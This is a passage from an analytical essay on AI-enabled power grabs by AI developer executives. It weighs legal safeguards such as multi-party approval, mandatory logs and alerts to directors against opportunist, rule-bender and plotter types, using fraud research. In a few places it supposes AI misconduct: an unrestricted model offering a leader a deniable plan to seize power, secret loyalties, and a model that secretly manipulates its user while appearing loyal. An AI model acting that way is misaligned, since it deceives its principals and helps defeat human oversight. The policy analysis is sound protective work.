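with 3 participants: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, or 27 percent

Even the fictional chief executive needs a few submissive employees to give him the last permissions. The AI Futures Project says that better security would have required multi-party authorization for him too. As long as people had to give the approvals, he would need at least one accomplice, however much of the other work AI took over.

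### Why removable safeguards still help

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend. They still expect the safeguards to lower the risk, mainly because many people who would take power if it were easy would not go to great lengths to get it. They imagine a leader who asks an unrestricted model how to achieve his aims. The response is that seizing power would work best, and it includes a plan he could plausibly deny. He might never have considered this if he had only an ordinary model.

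Directors and officials also have reason to resist the removal of a safeguard, since directors may lose a veto and officials may no longer be able to see what the developer is doing. The executive will want an excuse, and the most convenient one is that safeguards slow research. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, managers use that argument to defeat engineers who want stricter ethical limits on an internal AI system. The less of researchers' time a safeguard takes, the weaker this excuse is. A legal duty would go further, because managers would no longer be entitled to decide for themselves whether to have the safeguard.

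Davidson and colleagues argue that nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have an interest in rules that restrain everyone. Leaders have sometimes reasoned this way. The AI Futures Project quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued against a company structure that would let one person become a dictator. But the argument weakens once one developer pulls ahead, because its chief executive then has good reason to expect to be the one who could seize power. Legislators would find it easier to win leaders' support while no developer has a clear lead.

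A legal duty would also help subordinates. If a chief executive tells an administrator to switch off a log that only company policy requires, the administrator has two conflicting instructions from management. If a statute requires the log, the administrator can reply that obeying would be a crime, and the order itself becomes evidence. WorldCom's accountants followed illegal orders, though, so administrators would also need protection from dismissal.

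The duty could also change what employees expect of one another. On AXRP, Davidson described a theory of military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. It holds that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to make success look certain, for instance by telling a meeting of commanders that everyone has already agreed. An executive could similarly let each employee assume that the lawyers and directors had approved an order. The comparison is only an analogy, but some of WorldCom's staff made a similar assumption. An automatic alert to the directors and the regulator would make that bluff harder to sustain.

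### Opportunists, rule-benders and plotters

How much a mandate would achieve depends on the kind of executive. An opportunist takes power if doing so is easy. A rule-bender takes small liberties that seem justified at the time, then larger ones. A plotter has already decided to seize power and is willing to plan around the safeguards.

| | Opportunist | Rule-bender | Plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Removes the easy chance, which may be enough | Blocks big steps, but he will ask for small exceptions | Delays him and forces him to find another route |
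| Required accomplices | He may be too embarrassed to ask | Colleagues may find each exception reasonable | He will choose loyal people, and any of them could talk |
| Evidence | Matters little if he never starts | Shows him and the directors how the exceptions add up | May expose him before he succeeds |
| Punishment | Deters him, because he has a good deal to lose | Deters little at first, because he sees nothing wrong | Deters him only as far as he expects to fail |
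| Main support | Experiments, and the link in finance between weak controls and fraud | SEC cases show that the type is common, not that the remedy works | Mostly argument |

The best evidence on opportunists comes from another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, who randomly assigned 597 people to different ways of reporting die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75 percent when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and to about 15 percent when they could turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" toward "maximize profit". Because the assignment was random, the difference came from the situation, not the participants' characters. If an approval form makes an executive state in writing what he wants a model for, he loses the comfort of being vague. The experiment involved cents, so we can't assume the effect would be as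 large when the prize is power.

Rule-benders seem to be the most common type in accounting. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, studied 49 companies that the SEC had accused of misreporting between 1996 and 2003. In 36 of them, the misreporting began with an overoptimistic figure that was not necessarily deliberate. When results fell short of what managers had hoped, they knowingly misstated larger and larger amounts to cover the old overstatement and keep up the trend. Overconfidence seems to be part of the reason, although the evidence for it was clearer in two larger samples than in these cases.

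Davidson expects something similar at AI developers. He thinks their leaders are quite likely to use AI to increase their own influence a little, and less likely to take an egregious step such as creating a secret loyalty. A mandate could interrupt the slide by making every exception expire and sending the directors a running list of exceptions. The finance evidence doesn't show that this would work. The 36 companies' boards resembled those of similar companies that the SEC had not accused, so an ordinary board may not notice the slide. But the sample was small, and the misreporting predates audits of controls under Sarbanes-Oxley.

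In the other 13 cases, the SEC described executives who acted mainly for personal gain. Schrand and Zechman place Enron, HealthSouth, Adelphia and Tyco in this group. These companies more often invented revenue outright, and they continued and even increased the false reporting after their performance improved. They are the closest financial parallel to an executive who wants power, and they give little reason to think that controls alone would stop such a person.

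An AI developer may be even less able to restrain such an executive. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service.

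A mandate could make a power grab riskier for an executive. He would have to recruit approvers, deceive them or break the law openly, and each course creates witnesses or records. He also can't be certain that the AI is loyal to him, a problem no fraudulent finance chief had. The AI Futures Project observes that a model that served him and a model that was using him would look almost identical until the end. His safest course may be to wait until AI has replaced the staff who could object, or to lobby for a weaker law, so the safeguards would need to be in force before either happens. The directors would also have to be willing to remove him over a refused request or a disabled log, before he had done any harm visible to outsiders.
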